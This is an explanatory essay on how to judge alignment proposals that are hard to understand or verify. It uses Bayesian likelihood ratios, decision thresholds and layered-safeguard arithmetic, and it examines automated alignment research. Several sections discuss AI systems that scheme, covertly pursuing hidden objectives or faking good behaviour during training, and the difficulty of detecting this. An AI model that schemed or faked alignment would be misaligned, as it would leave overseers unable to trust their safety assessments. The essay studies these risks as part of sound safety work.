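# Evaluating alignment proposals that are hard for humans to understand or check

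## What makes an alignment proposal hard to understand or hard to check

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers, or people more broadly, intend. This gets harder as the systems become more capable. TIME magazine gives the example of a chief executive who asks GPT-4, a model from 2023, how to maximise her company's profits. She would probably notice if its advice led to bankruptcy. A far more capable system might give her a plan too complex for her to evaluate, and if that system had goals of its own, she would have no easy way to find out.

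An alignment proposal is a plan for preventing this, together with an argument that the plan will work. Some proposals are training methods that a newcomer can understand quickly, while others require graduate mathematics. AI systems may soon write their own proposals too. The evaluator, who may be a researcher, a reviewer, a company or an official, can get stuck for several different reasons, and a remedy for one often doesn't help with another.

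### What a proposal consists of

A proposal has a mechanism (what people will build or do), a set of assumptions, and an argument that these will lead to a system that behaves as intended. A good example is the plan to let AI systems do the alignment research, which is a leading proposal. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, sets out this plan and criticises it.

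The mechanism runs in generations. Agent N works with human researchers on how to align its more capable successor, Agent N+1. Their product is an overall safety assessment, an estimate of

P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence),

where scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is good enough, the developers release Agent N+1 and put it to work on the assessment of Agent N+2.

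The argument works like a mathematical induction. The first premise is that Agent 0 is not scheming. The second is that if Agent N is sound and the next agent is only slightly more capable, then Agent N and its human colleagues can do the research that Agent N+1 requires. Repeating this step enough times leads to a system of any power. If either premise fails, the whole proposal fails. A footnote adds a third premise, that the assessment must also estimate whether people will be able to judge Agent N+1's research well enough to assess Agent N+2. An agent with no hidden objective could still fail that condition.

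### Why nobody can simply try it

Researchers can't safely test alignment by putting a powerful system where it could do serious harm and watching whether it does any. Charlie Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, calls tasks with this problem "unsafe to verify". Researchers instead measure stand-ins, which Bowkis and colleagues call alignment proxies: evaluations of honesty, experiments on models deliberately given a flaw, and readings taken from inside the network. Someone then has to judge how much these proxies reveal about whether the system would do serious harm. Capabilities researchers have it easier, since they can train a model, score it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat.

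Other sciences survive bad judgement because they have time to correct it. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed, without much evidence, in the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light. Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905 forced them to give it up. But people who mistakenly believe that a powerful AI system is safe could release it before anyone finds the mistake.

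Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic who previously worked at OpenAI, thinks a good deal of alignment can be measured. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he describes automated auditing, in which one AI agent tries to provoke a model into misbehaving and another model grades the transcript. Anthropic's models improved a lot on this measure over six months of 2025, and other tests and users' impressions agreed. He calls the measure very imperfect but the best available. A proposal about present-day models can fail these tests, but the tests work because people can still read what the models write. Once people can't, Leike expects the work to feel like raising a score on a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust. The untestable part of a proposal is therefore mostly the inference from today's systems to later ones.

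### Understanding and checking come apart

Someone understands a proposal if they can say what it claims, how its parts work together and what removing one would change. Checking the proposal means establishing whether its claims are true. People tend to confuse the two because in easy cases they happen at the same time.

A short theorem is an easy case. Suppose an AI system is considering an action worth some unknown amount U to its user. It can act, do nothing (worth 0), or ask the user, who knows U and gives permission exactly when U is positive. Asking is never worse on average:

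E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

If U is +10 or −6 with equal chance, acting yields 2 on average, doing nothing yields 0 and asking yields 5. The proof takes one sentence: whatever U is, the user's choice is at least as good as always acting or never acting, so it is at least as good on average. A reader can understand and check this in a few minutes, and can also see exactly which assumption to object to, namely that the user knows U, since real users often don't.

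An evaluator can check a proof without understanding it. A small program can confirm that every line of a formal proof follows from earlier ones, even if the proof runs to hundreds of thousands of lines. An evaluator who trusts the program has excellent grounds for believing the theorem but may have no idea why it is true.

The reverse combination is the common one in alignment. "Reward a model for honest answers, and it will be honest in general" is a proposal anyone can understand. Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes its extreme version with some humour: collect a pile of human feedback and hope for the best. Whether the hope is justified depends on generalisation, which is how a system behaves on tasks unlike those it trained on. Bowkis and colleagues split that hope into three claims:

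1. Success on the training task must go with success on the real one.
2. That link must survive the move from training into the world.
3. The performance itself must survive the move too.

They see the most trouble with the first claim. In their example, a model learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will become good at designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. If the existing tests don't reliably measure honesty, the training may achieve little. Someone would also have to grade the new experiments to find out whether the skill carried over, and if people could do that reliably, they would not have needed to train the model on prediction first.

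Experiments that Leike reports from his time at OpenAI give some evidence that intuition is a poor guide here. His team trained a small model on correct labels, had it label fresh data (mistakes included), and trained a larger model on those labels. The larger model did noticeably better than its teacher on a range of language tasks, but barely better on reward modelling, which means learning to score answers as human raters would. Reward modelling was the task the team cared about, and Leike remarks that the language results alone would have suggested a much better outcome. A small model is not a human supervisor, so this is reasoning by analogy, as Leike acknowledges. Still, the team found out where the method worked by checking the results against correct answers, which nobody has for a system beyond human judgement.

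A proposal is hardest to evaluate when readers can neither understand it nor check it. For example, a long informal argument about how a superintelligent system would reason, using concepts its author invented, may be hard to understand and contain nothing to measure. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says that evaluators of such conceptual work have to rely on "just thinking about it". He groups it with philosophy, futurism and some political debate, where people have a much weaker record of reaching agreement than in the natural sciences. He is more hopeful about experimental alignment research, which he thinks people can evaluate roughly as they evaluate normal science.

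### Difficulty in the text and in the reader

Sometimes a proposal is hard to check because it is badly written. Its terms change meaning, it skips a step, or it states its main assumption only late in the text. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a blogger who spot-checks claims in non-fiction books, calls the missing quality epistemic legibility. Her *Epistemic Legibility* defines it as the ease with which a reader can identify the claims that support a work's conclusion and work out how to check them. For example, "Historically, England was rich" is much less legible than a figure for English GDP in 1700 given with the estimation method and the tax records behind it.

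Her GDP figure is also nonsense. She produced it by hitting keys at random, to show that legibility is independent of truth. She thinks Carol Dweck's *Mindset*, a book on how people's beliefs about whether ability can be developed affect what they achieve, is very wrong, and she can say where because Dweck was so clear about her evidence. For instance, Dweck set down exactly what the experimenters told the children in an experiment on praise. She thinks a short essay by Ray Arnold, which argues that anyone coordinating thousands of people has about five words to do it with, is obviously right at its core. But Arnold gives no evidence, so a reader who disagreed would have nothing specific to challenge. Public health agencies were both wrong and illegible early in the covid pandemic. They said the virus could not be airborne because its particles were larger than 5 microns, and gave no source.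 Somebody eventually spent dozens to hundreds of hours tracing the number, probably to studies of tuberculosis, a disease that has to get deeper into the lungs than most.

So an evaluator has reason to examine a clear proposal, but not yet to believe it. Readers are also poor judges of how legible a work is until they try to check it. Van Nostrand expected James C. Scott's *Against the Grain*, a history of the earliest states, to be her easiest spot check. When she looked up the date of the first walled state, she found that Scott had written three chapters without defining "state".

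A proposal can also be hard to understand because a particular reader lacks the background it assumes. *Inferential Distance*, a glossary entry on the forum LessWrong, defines the term as the number of steps or concepts a person needs before they can understand a point. A physicist who had never heard of the theory of evolution could easily follow the evidence for it, but someone with no concept of scientific evidence would need much more explanation first. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the alignment field, argued in *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (2007) that people habitually underestimate this distance because humans evolved in small bands where everyone shared the same background knowledge. The evolutionary explanation is a conjecture, but anyone who has sat through a specialist's talk will recognise the habit. Infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of learning under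 deep uncertainty, is the usual example of alignment work at a large inferential distance from almost everyone.

An illegible text can leave readers thinking they understood it when they didn't. Van Nostrand compares this to a computer program that fails silently. A legible text that is beyond its readers is more like a program that fails with a useful error message, because they can tell that they didn't understand. The usual cause of false understanding is a technical term that is also an ordinary word, and in alignment such terms can mislead even specialists. For example, Bowkis and colleagues count any covert, strategic pursuit of a hidden objective as scheming, while other common definitions cover only systems that behave well in training in order to gain power later. An assessment that finds a low risk of scheming in the narrower sense doesn't rule out a high risk in the broader sense,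 and a reader who assumes the wrong definition will get no warning.

### Difficulty in the subject

Better writing and better-educated readers don't remove every difficulty. One that remains is the number of interacting parts. Bowkis and colleagues observe that groups of research results can depend on one another even when no two of them do. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, and consider three statements: the first coin is heads, the second coin is heads, and exactly one coin is heads. The three can't all be true, even though each has probability 1/2 and any two are independent. Multiplying their probabilities would wrongly give a 1/8 chance that all three are true. An evaluator who examines every assumption of a proposal, and then every pair, can therefore still miss that the assumptions can't all be true together.

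A proposal can also be hard to check simply because there is so much of it. A safety assessment might rest on ten thousand experiments, each of them simple. Padding is the author's fault, but sometimes the conclusion really does depend on that much evidence. The volume is then inherent to the subject, and reviewers under pressure to read quickly will miss more.

A proposal might also rest on concepts that humans lack. An AI system might argue from a way of categorizing the world that no human has, or from a rule of thumb it learned from patterns across vast amounts of data. People can study to fill in missing background, but there may be no course of study that teaches these concepts. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that solutions for superintelligence may rest on them. Leike expects humans to be able to follow the work of at least the first automated alignment researchers, since these would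 be about as capable as the humans checking them and would work in the same field. Both views could be right if arguments that humans lack the concepts for come later, though how much later is an open question.

Other claims cannot be checked with any available test. The field describes these using Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks, which Bowkis and colleagues adopt. On a crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the answer. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may differ. Tasks fall on a spectrum between the two. *Benchmarking Real Work* (2026), an essay on measuring AI capabilities, distinguishes fuzzy tasks with unclear goals from those with clear goals whose achievement is hard to confirm. "Make the system respect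 human values" is an example of the first kind, while "make sure the system never schemes" is mostly an example of the second, once someone has settled the definition of scheming.

Fuzzy tasks can be easy to judge. People readily recognise a picture of a bus, though few could write down what makes it one. The dangerous fuzzy tasks are those that are hard to supervise, where human judgement is systematically wrong and adding reviewers with the same bias doesn't help. Leike concedes that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025 despite working on them for much of the year. He is reassured that decisions of taste take up only a small share of research time, but time seems the wrong measure of their importance. Deciding whether a set of experiments bears on a future system might take an afternoon, and the whole safety assessment could depend on it. A reader's comment on his essay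 adds that supposedly crisp work involves fuzzy judgement throughout, in choices such as what to plot and which patterns to flag. If that is right, an evaluator can't isolate the fuzzy part of a proposal and inspect it separately.

### Understanding the proposal and understanding the AI

An alignment proposal can be hard to understand because the plan itself is unclear or because the AI it would produce is opaque. Arbital, an online encyclopedia of alignment ideas, addresses the AI's opacity in its *Understandability principle*, which is that the more designers understand of what goes on inside their AI, the more likely they are to succeed in aligning it. According to the entry itself, the principle is broad enough to verge on a slogan, and the only people known to dispute it see no need for deliberate alignment work at all. Because nearly everyone in the field accepts the principle, it is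 not much help in choosing between their proposals. Yudkowsky's narrower effability principle, which is that an AI is safer the better people can describe how the smaller pieces of its thinking relate to each other, is more contested.

Neither principle concerns how hard the proposal is to read. A training method can be as simple as asking people which of two answers they prefer, then adjusting the model until it gives answers of the preferred kind. This easily understood method produces a network of billions of numbers whose workings its own makers largely cannot explain. Conversely, a difficult mathematical design might aim at a system that stores its preferences in an explicit form that people can look up, which is one of the design goals Arbital derives from its principle.

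How much it matters that a machine is opaque depends on what else the evaluator can inspect. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* Carlsmith distinguishes verifying a system's output from verifying the process behind it, and suggests that much of the alignment problem is coping as people become less able to rely on verifying output. People can manage without knowing how the network arrived at its answers as long as they can judge those answers. After that, they need some view of the process, which the two-step recipe, though clear, doesn't provide.

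## Does difficulty count as evidence against a proposal?

An evaluator who can't follow a proposal will often suspect that it is wrong. Whether the suspicion is reasonable depends on how often a proposal that works would confuse them just as much, and people seldom estimate that.

### The likelihood-ratio test

A proposal is sound if it would do what its author claims. Difficulty is evidence against soundness only if unsound proposals are hard to understand more often than sound ones. The fact that many unsound proposals are hard to understand doesn't show this, because sound ones might be hard just as often.

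Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns this into a calculation:

odds after = odds before × P(hard | sound) / P(hard | unsound).

Whether difficulty counts for or against a proposal depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the fraction of sound proposals that are hard to understand or check divided by the fraction of unsound ones that are. Suppose an evaluator thinks 10% of alignment proposals are sound, so 1,000 proposals include 100 sound ones and 900 unsound ones. If 80% of the sound ones and 50% of the unsound ones are hard, there are 80 hard sound proposals and 450 hard unsound ones. A hard proposal then has an 80/530 chance of being sound, or 15%, so difficulty counts in its favour. If instead 30% of the sound ones and 60% of the unsound ones are hard, the chance is 30/570, or 5%, so difficulty counts against it.

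| Sound proposals that are hard | Unsound proposals that are hard | Chance of soundness if hard | Chance of soundness if easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 15% | 4% |
| 30% | 60% | 5% | 16% |
| 95% | 95% | 10% | 10% |
| 10% | 60% | 2% | 20% |

All of these rates are invented, but readers can still use the last column to check their intuitions. The results for hard and easy proposals have to average out to the original 10%. So an evaluator who trusts hard proposals less has to trust easy ones more, and one who mistakes obscurity for depth has to trust clear proposals less. No row puts any proposal above 20%, so with rates like these, difficulty can change an evaluator's opinion but can't come close to showing that a proposal works.

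### Where the rates come from

Nobody can measure these rates for alignment proposals yet, because the field has no agreed list of sound ones. The closest evidence comes from scientific papers.

*Linguistic Obfuscation in Fraudulent Science* (Markowitz and Hancock, 2016) compared 253 papers retracted for faked or manipulated data with 253 unretracted papers, matched where possible by journal, year and subject. Markowitz and Hancock gave each paper an obfuscation score, which rose with jargon, abstract wording and causal terms and fell with readable sentences and positive emotion words. On average, the fraudulent papers scored higher and cited about three and a half more references. Markowitz and Hancock took the extra references as a sign that the fraudsters wanted to make their claims harder to check.

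But the two groups overlapped so much that the score was nearly useless for judging a single paper. A statistical model that used the score's components flagged 60.5% of the fraudulent papers and 46% of the others. That is a likelihood ratio of about 1.3, so a flag would raise a 50% suspicion of fraud to 57%. The effect might well be weaker for alignment proposals, because most people with an unsound proposal presumably believe in it and have nothing to hide.

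The same feature of a text can also be a sign of higher quality in some papers and lower quality in others. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, measured the complexity of the writing in preprints from 2023 to mid-2024, and used publication in a peer-reviewed venue as a rough measure of quality. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers that people seemed to have written unaided, but a lower chance among papers whose abstracts showed signs of help from a language model. The researchers found the same reversal in referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference. They explain that complex, polished prose used to take effort and some command of the subject, whereas a language model can now produce it with almost no effort from the writer. Their method of detecting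 AI help is imperfect, the results are correlations, and the data predate much more capable models, so the size of the effect today is unknown.

Both studies used the same readability formula, but they differed in their comparison class, meaning the group of texts among which the evaluator is trying to tell good from bad. In one, fraudulent papers tended to be less readable than unretracted papers from the same journal. In the other, among preprints written unaided, those that were later published tended to be less readable than those that stayed unpublished. A long alignment proposal from a stranger might belong to a group in which most of the hard texts are muddled, while an equally hard proposal from someone whose earlier theorems have held up belongs to a different group.

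The kind of difficulty matters as well. Terms that change meaning halfway through are a bad sign, since an argument may seem to work only because it uses a word in two senses. Unfamiliar mathematics is a much weaker sign in either direction. Length is ambiguous because it may come from padding or from answering every objection.

Whether difficulty counts as evidence also depends on the reader. Someone without the relevant training finds nearly every technical proposal hard, sound or not, so their confusion is no evidence either way (third row of the table, likelihood ratio 1). A specialist can usually follow sound work in her own field, so her confusion cuts the probability from 10% to 2% (fourth row). Two people can therefore get lost in the same proposal and have good reason to draw different conclusions. To judge which row applies to them, evaluators could check how often they get lost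 in work that later turned out to be right.

### More steps, more places to fail

People who distrust hard proposals often have a reason to expect the unfavourable rates, and the most common reason is arithmetic. It has four premises:

1. A hard proposal has more steps than an easy one.
2. Every step has to hold.
3. Each step has a real chance of failing.
4. The steps succeed or fail independently.

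If each step independently has a 95% chance of holding, a proposal with five steps has a 77% chance of working, while one with twenty has a 36% chance.

The first premise is mistaken because a proposal can depend on steps it doesn't state. "Reward a model for honest answers, and it will be honest in general" is one sentence, but Bowkis and colleagues showed that it depends on several separate claims about generalisation. An evaluator who counts only stated assumptions will favour authors who leave theirs out over authors who list them.

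In practice, this style of argument has gone wrong at the third and fourth premises. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* describes an August 2015 forecast in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and so about 2% overall. By late March Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but the prediction-market estimate was 75%.

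Yudkowsky named the error in the Arbital entry *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. The entry explains that each stage needs a conditional probability, the chance of passing it given that all the earlier ones were passed. If Trump has already won four stages, the forecaster's original picture of him was probably wrong, and people find it hard to imagine how far they would have to revise it. They also prefer middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make almost anything look unlikely, and a motivated sceptic can always add another.

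The same thing happens with proposals, because the same author wrote all the steps. Suppose half of all authors get each step right 99% of the time and the other half 91%. The average is still 95%, but the chance that all twenty steps hold is now 48%, compared with 36% if the steps were independent. An evaluator who checks ten steps and finds them all correct has also learned something about the author, and should put the chance that the other ten hold at 75%, compared with 60% if the steps were independent.

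The reliability of each step also matters more than the number of steps. If an argument has twenty steps and each is 99.9% likely to be correct, the whole argument is about 98% likely to be correct. A step in a careful mathematical argument can be that reliable, but a step such as "and this will carry over to much more capable systems" usually isn't.

Yudkowsky's conclusion that people should give up this way of estimating altogether seems too strong, because the probability that several things all happen is the product of the right conditional probabilities. Jeff Kaufman, whose step-by-step estimate about cryonics was one of Yudkowsky's two examples of failure, defends the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*. He says that it makes people think through the steps and guards against the planning fallacy, the habit of expecting plans to go more smoothly than they do. He adds that it does pretty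 well in sales, where people routinely use it to predict how many potential customers will get through each stage. But sales predictions can draw on plenty of past data, which alignment proposals lack. For these proposals, the method is probably most useful for finding the weakest step, and the final number deserves little trust.

### Extra parts can add reliability

The remaining premise, that every step has to hold, is false for some designs. A proposal might contain several safeguards, any one of which would be enough. If three safeguards each have a 70% chance of working and fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%. This proposal has more parts and takes longer to understand than one with a single safeguard, but it is much more likely to succeed.

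The benefit of combining safeguards therefore depends on how independent their failures are. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, note that if ten safeguards each have a 10% chance of failing and their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they all fail under exactly the same conditions, that chance is 10%, and nine of them add nothing. Intermediate cases can be nearly as bad. If the three safeguards above share a weakness that defeats all of them 20% of the time, and each still works 70% of the time overall, their combined reliability falls from 97% to about 80%.

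To see how much the weaknesses of real alignment techniques overlap, Dung and Mai checked seven of them against seven conditions that could make a technique fail, such as a sudden jump in capability or a model that learns early to fake good behaviour. Three of the techniques are cheap and fit easily into current practice: training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. All three could fail under the same five conditions, so a proposal that combines them offers less protection than it appears to. Debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge, shares only one weakness with representation engineering, which adjusts the internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty. That weakness, which six of the seven techniques have, is that a model may generalise from its alignment training in a dangerous way. Dung and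 Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on their own judgement of each technique under each condition. Still, it gives evaluators good reason to ask what single event would defeat every layer of a proposal.

*Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue Yudkowsky wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is more critical of layered defences. One character imagines an amateur who invents twenty clever-looking codes and applies them in turn, assuming they can't all be breakable, only for an intern at an intelligence agency to break them all in an afternoon. Yudkowsky accepts extra defences as long as they don't make the system harder to understand, but he wants one main defence that should work by itself and rests on as few assumptions as possible.

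Reducing the number of assumptions can make a proposal more complicated. In the dialogue, Yudkowsky recalls someone objecting that an AI was unlikely to improve itself dangerously fast overnight. He answered that a design shouldn't depend on that guess. The system could measure its own improvement and suspend itself past a set limit until a programmer had looked at it. This design uses an extra mechanism to avoid relying on an assumption. He also remarks that two true assumptions are better than one false one, so counting assumptions isn't enough to rank proposals.

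Authors can also abuse the appeal to layers. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, describes the reverse of Silver's mistake, in which someone lists many routes to an outcome, gives each a moderate probability, and concludes that the outcome is nearly certain. If five independent safeguards each have a 50% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 97%. If the true chance for each is 10%, that falls to 41%.

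### Mistakes that nobody finds

A different complaint about hard proposals is that complexity hides mistakes. This is true, and evaluators often draw the wrong conclusion from it.

Suppose a hard proposal and an easy one each start with a 10% chance of being sound, and reviewers find nothing wrong with either. If the easy one had a flaw, they would have caught it 90% of the time, so its probability of being sound rises to 0.10/(0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10), or 53%. They would have caught a flaw in the hard one only 20% of the time, so its probability rises to 12%. The review doesn't make the hard proposal less likely to be sound, but it raises the probability only slightly.

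Among proposals that have survived criticism, though, difficulty is a bad sign, even if it wasn't one at the start. Suppose 10 out of 100 proposals are sound, and half of the sound ones and half of the unsound ones are hard. Criticism with the catch rates above leaves all 10 sound proposals, between 4 and 5 easy unsound ones, and 36 hard unsound ones. About 20% of the survivors are sound, but only 12% of the hard survivors are. So "nobody has refuted it" is much weaker evidence for a hard proposal than for an easy one, and people who offer it as a defence are relying on critics' inability to find the flaw.

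### Authors who can't explain themselves

Readers also infer that an author who fails to explain an idea probably doesn't understand it, since people who understand an idea can usually explain it. Yudkowsky's request for a simple principle in place of a large diagram partly reflects this reasoning.

An author's failure to explain a proposal is stronger evidence of confusion when the listener is a specialist in the same field. An author who can't tell such a listener what would go wrong without a given part of the design is probably confused. Failing to explain functional analysis to an official over lunch doesn't suggest confusion, because no mathematician could do it. Most people can't understand most of a graduate mathematics textbook, even though nearly all of it is true.

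A fluent written explanation is also weaker evidence of understanding than it used to be, for the reason Kusumegi and colleagues give. Answers to unexpected questions in conversation are harder to fake.

Some people instead distrust simple answers. Capable researchers have worked on alignment for many years and would probably have found a simple solution if one existed. This reasoning might lead someone to the first row of the table, in which most sound proposals are hard. The argument works well against simple ideas that researchers have already tried, such as asking the system nicely or switching it off when it misbehaves.

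It works less well against simple ideas that nobody has considered. Commenters on Wei Dai's essay *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) discuss an example. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert pointed out that the simplest neural networks couldn't learn the XOR function, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. By one commenter's account, this stopped research on neural networks for ten years. The remedy was backpropagation, which traces an error backwards through the layers to find how much each connection contributed to it. It needs little more than the chain rule from calculus. According to another commenter, somebody had invented its modern form as early as 1970, but nobody applied it to neural networks until 1982.

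### When a check makes difficulty irrelevant

Difficulty is indirect evidence. An evaluator can use it to infer what sort of proposal this is likely to be, but it stops mattering once somebody has examined the proposal itself by a reliable method.

In the table's first two rows, a hard proposal had a 15% or 5% chance of being sound, depending on the assumed rates. Suppose it then passes a test that 99.9% of sound proposals pass and only 0.1% of unsound ones do. The 15% becomes 99.4% and the 5% becomes 98.2%. Two evaluators whose estimates differed by a factor of three because they disagreed about what difficulty meant now nearly agree. If 1% of unsound proposals pass the test instead, the estimates rise to about 95% and 85%, so some of the disagreement remains.

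This works only if the test's errors are unrelated to how hard the proposal is. A program that verifies each line of a formal proof meets this condition, because it is no more likely to make mistakes on a difficult proof than on an easy one. Approval from a panel of reviewers doesn't, even if it is unanimous, when they found the argument as baffling as the evaluator did. A test also settles only the claim it tests. Verifying a theorem about an idealised agent leaves the evaluator as uncertain as before about whether the theorem applies to a real one.

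### Three verdicts

People who say they "don't buy" a proposal may mean that it is probably false, which is a claim about the world and needs evidence such as a known flaw or a low likelihood ratio. They may instead mean that it is not yet supported, which is a claim about the evidence so far. Or they may mean that nobody should rely on it, which is a claim about a decision and depends on the stakes.

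Whether a proposal is likely to be sound, whether it is worth funding or relying on, and whether an evaluator has support for it are separate questions. A developer might be reckless to stake a great deal on a proposal with an 80% chance of being sound, while one with a 5% chance may be well worth a year's funding. If an evaluator hasn't read a manuscript, its claims are unsupported as far as that evaluator is concerned, whatever it contains.

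Difficulty alone usually justifies only the conclusion that a proposal is not yet supported. The evaluator hasn't been able to test the reasons given for it, so the probability that it is sound should stay close to where it started. To conclude that the proposal is probably false, the evaluator needs some reason to think that this kind of difficulty, for this reader, is more common among unsound proposals. The starting probability may also have been low already, but then the difficulty isn't what makes the proposal probably false. To decide against relying on the proposal, the evaluator needs a threshold for how probable its soundness must be.

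### The threshold for acting

Let p be the probability that the proposal is sound, B the benefit of relying on it if it works, and L the loss if it fails. The expected gain from relying on it is

pB − (1 − p)L.

This is positive when p(B + L) > L, which means that

p > L / (B + L).

If the loss is as large as the benefit, the threshold is 50%. It rises to 91% if the loss is ten times the benefit, and to 99.9% if the loss is a thousand times the benefit. For a small research grant, the loss is just the money. If the possible benefit is fifty times as large, the threshold is about 2%, so even the hard proposal at 5% passes. The same evaluator can therefore consistently fund a proposal and refuse to let anyone deploy a system that depends on it.

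The same formula has been part of medical decision theory for decades, although doctors have not widely adopted it. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write it as 1/(1 + B/H), where H is the harm of treating someone who doesn't have the disease. They warn that the probability and the stakes must be independent, since otherwise the doctor counts the same outcome twice. An evaluator can make a similar mistake by lowering p because a failure would be terrible, when L already accounts for the severity of failure. Djulbegovic and colleagues also show that people who weigh harms more heavily than benefits should have a higher threshold, so two officials can agree on every fact about a proposal and still reasonably disagree about using it.

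The calculation should count the risks of rejecting a proposal, because the company might then use a worse one, or a less careful competitor might develop advanced AI first. The medical version of the formula already allows for the risks of not acting. It defines benefit as the difference in outcome between treating and not treating a patient who has the disease, and harm as the difference between not treating and treating a patient who doesn't.

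On a scale from 0 for a catastrophe to 100 for success, relying on the proposal yields 100 if it is sound and 0 if it isn't. If waiting is worth 90 either way, then B is 10, L is 90 and the threshold is 90%. If waiting carries a 40% risk of catastrophe through someone else's system, it is worth 60, so B is 40, L is 60 and the threshold drops to 60%. In a case this simple, the threshold equals the chance that the alternative turns out well, so it would be 30% if the alternative were a rival plan with a 30% chance of success.

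This does mean that in a bad enough situation people should rely on a proposal they think will probably fail. The proposal is no more likely to work in that situation, and estimating the risk of waiting matters as much as estimating the risk of the proposal. A developer who wants to go ahead can easily overestimate the danger of waiting, because a high estimate supports going ahead. Part of that danger also comes from competitors who reason the same way about the developer. Waiting can also include options such as using the system in a more limited way, which may be much safer than doing nothing while others race ahead.

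One of those options is to check further before deciding. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, gave doctors two thresholds. Below the lower one the doctor should withhold treatment, above the upper one the doctor should treat at once, and in between the doctor should run a test first. Applied to the case where waiting is worth 60, suppose a perfect check of the proposal is available and the delay costs 5 points. Checking is then worth

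100p + 60(1 − p) − 5.

Checking first beats waiting when p is above 12.5%, and it beats acting immediately when p is below about 92%. The hard proposal at 15% is therefore worth checking, but the one at 5% is not. Hard proposals take more effort to check, though, and if the check uses up 20 points, it is worth doing only when p is between 50% and 67%, which rules out both proposals. An evaluator can thus have a good reason to set a hard proposal aside without thinking that difficulty makes it less likely to be true. Finding ways to check proposals with less effort can also make it worthwhile to examine some that would otherwise be set aside.

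### Objections can be hard to understand too

A criticism of a proposal can be as hard to understand as the proposal itself, and someone who ignores everything they can't follow will ignore that criticism too.

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, distinguishes legible safety problems, which company leaders and policymakers can see and understand, from illegible ones, which are obscure or fall into a common blind spot. Leaders are unlikely to deploy a system, or allow its deployment, while a legible problem appears unsolved, but they may well go ahead with illegible problems unsolved. Solving a legible problem therefore removes a reason to delay deployment and leaves less time to work on the illegible ones. Wei Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value for preventing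 an existential catastrophe. He considers making an illegible problem legible almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then wait for the solution.

The argument assumes that leaders will hold off on deploying a system when they understand its problems, which several commenters doubted. One pointed out that about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a 200-million-dollar contract with the company. Another expected competition to make leaders deploy a system even after learning that it had a 20% chance of catastrophic unsolved problems. If they are right, solving legible problems does little to hasten deployment, since leaders weren't waiting for the solutions, and making problems legible would achieve less than Wei Dai hopes. The argument still has some force if leaders hold off only sometimes, in proportion to how often they do.

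Wei Dai raises a counterargument that he attributes to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop training on human feedback. It holds that legible problems are sometimes prerequisites for less legible ones, so learning to align current models builds the knowledge needed for later ones. Wei Dai replies that this depends on the details, and that there may be even less legible problems that are safer to work on. A commenter adds that legibility comes in degrees, and that people often come to understand a half-understood problem by trying to solve it. The commenter seems right, and this makes the work Wei Dai favours harder to distinguish from the work he warns against.

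The most uncomfortable reply to *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* is that legibility might simply track importance. The commenter argued that many obscure problems are obscure because there isn't much to them, and that the essay will draw scarce talent away from urgent work. Asked for concrete examples, Wei Dai responded with a list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*. It includes the need for AI systems to be competent at philosophy before they can safely help with safety research, and the problem of illegible problems itself. Whether legibility tracks importance is the same likelihood-ratio question, applied to objections instead of proposals. Nobody knows how often important objections are hard to understand compared with unimportant ones.

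Someone deciding on proposals who disregards whatever is too hard to follow will reject a proposal that nobody understands, which seems cautious. If they treat objections the same way, they will also approve a simple proposal with a subtle flaw when the only people who can see the flaw can't explain it to them. One commenter suggests that the most important illegible problem may be that leaders probably don't realise they shouldn't decide based only on the problems they can understand.

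An official doesn't have to understand an objection to take some account of it. Suppose the official thinks a clear proposal has a 60% chance of being sound, and then a researcher raises an objection that the official can't follow. If this researcher raises such objections against 30% of sound proposals and 60% of unsound ones, the probability should fall to 43%. That reverses the decision if the official requires at least a 50% chance to approve a proposal. An objection the official can't follow shouldn't always lower the estimate, though. A critic who objects to everything objects to sound and unsound proposals equally often, so the official can leave the estimate at 60%.

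## Is checking an alignment proposal easier than inventing one?

In March 2022 Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, suggested that people might not have to solve the whole alignment problem themselves. *A minimal viable product for alignment* sets out an early version of the plan to have AI systems do alignment research. The first system would only need to be capable enough and safe enough to help. It could work faster than people and try many approaches at once. Leike asks readers to imagine the best of 100 alignment ideas sampled from a future language model, and then the best of 1,000,000.

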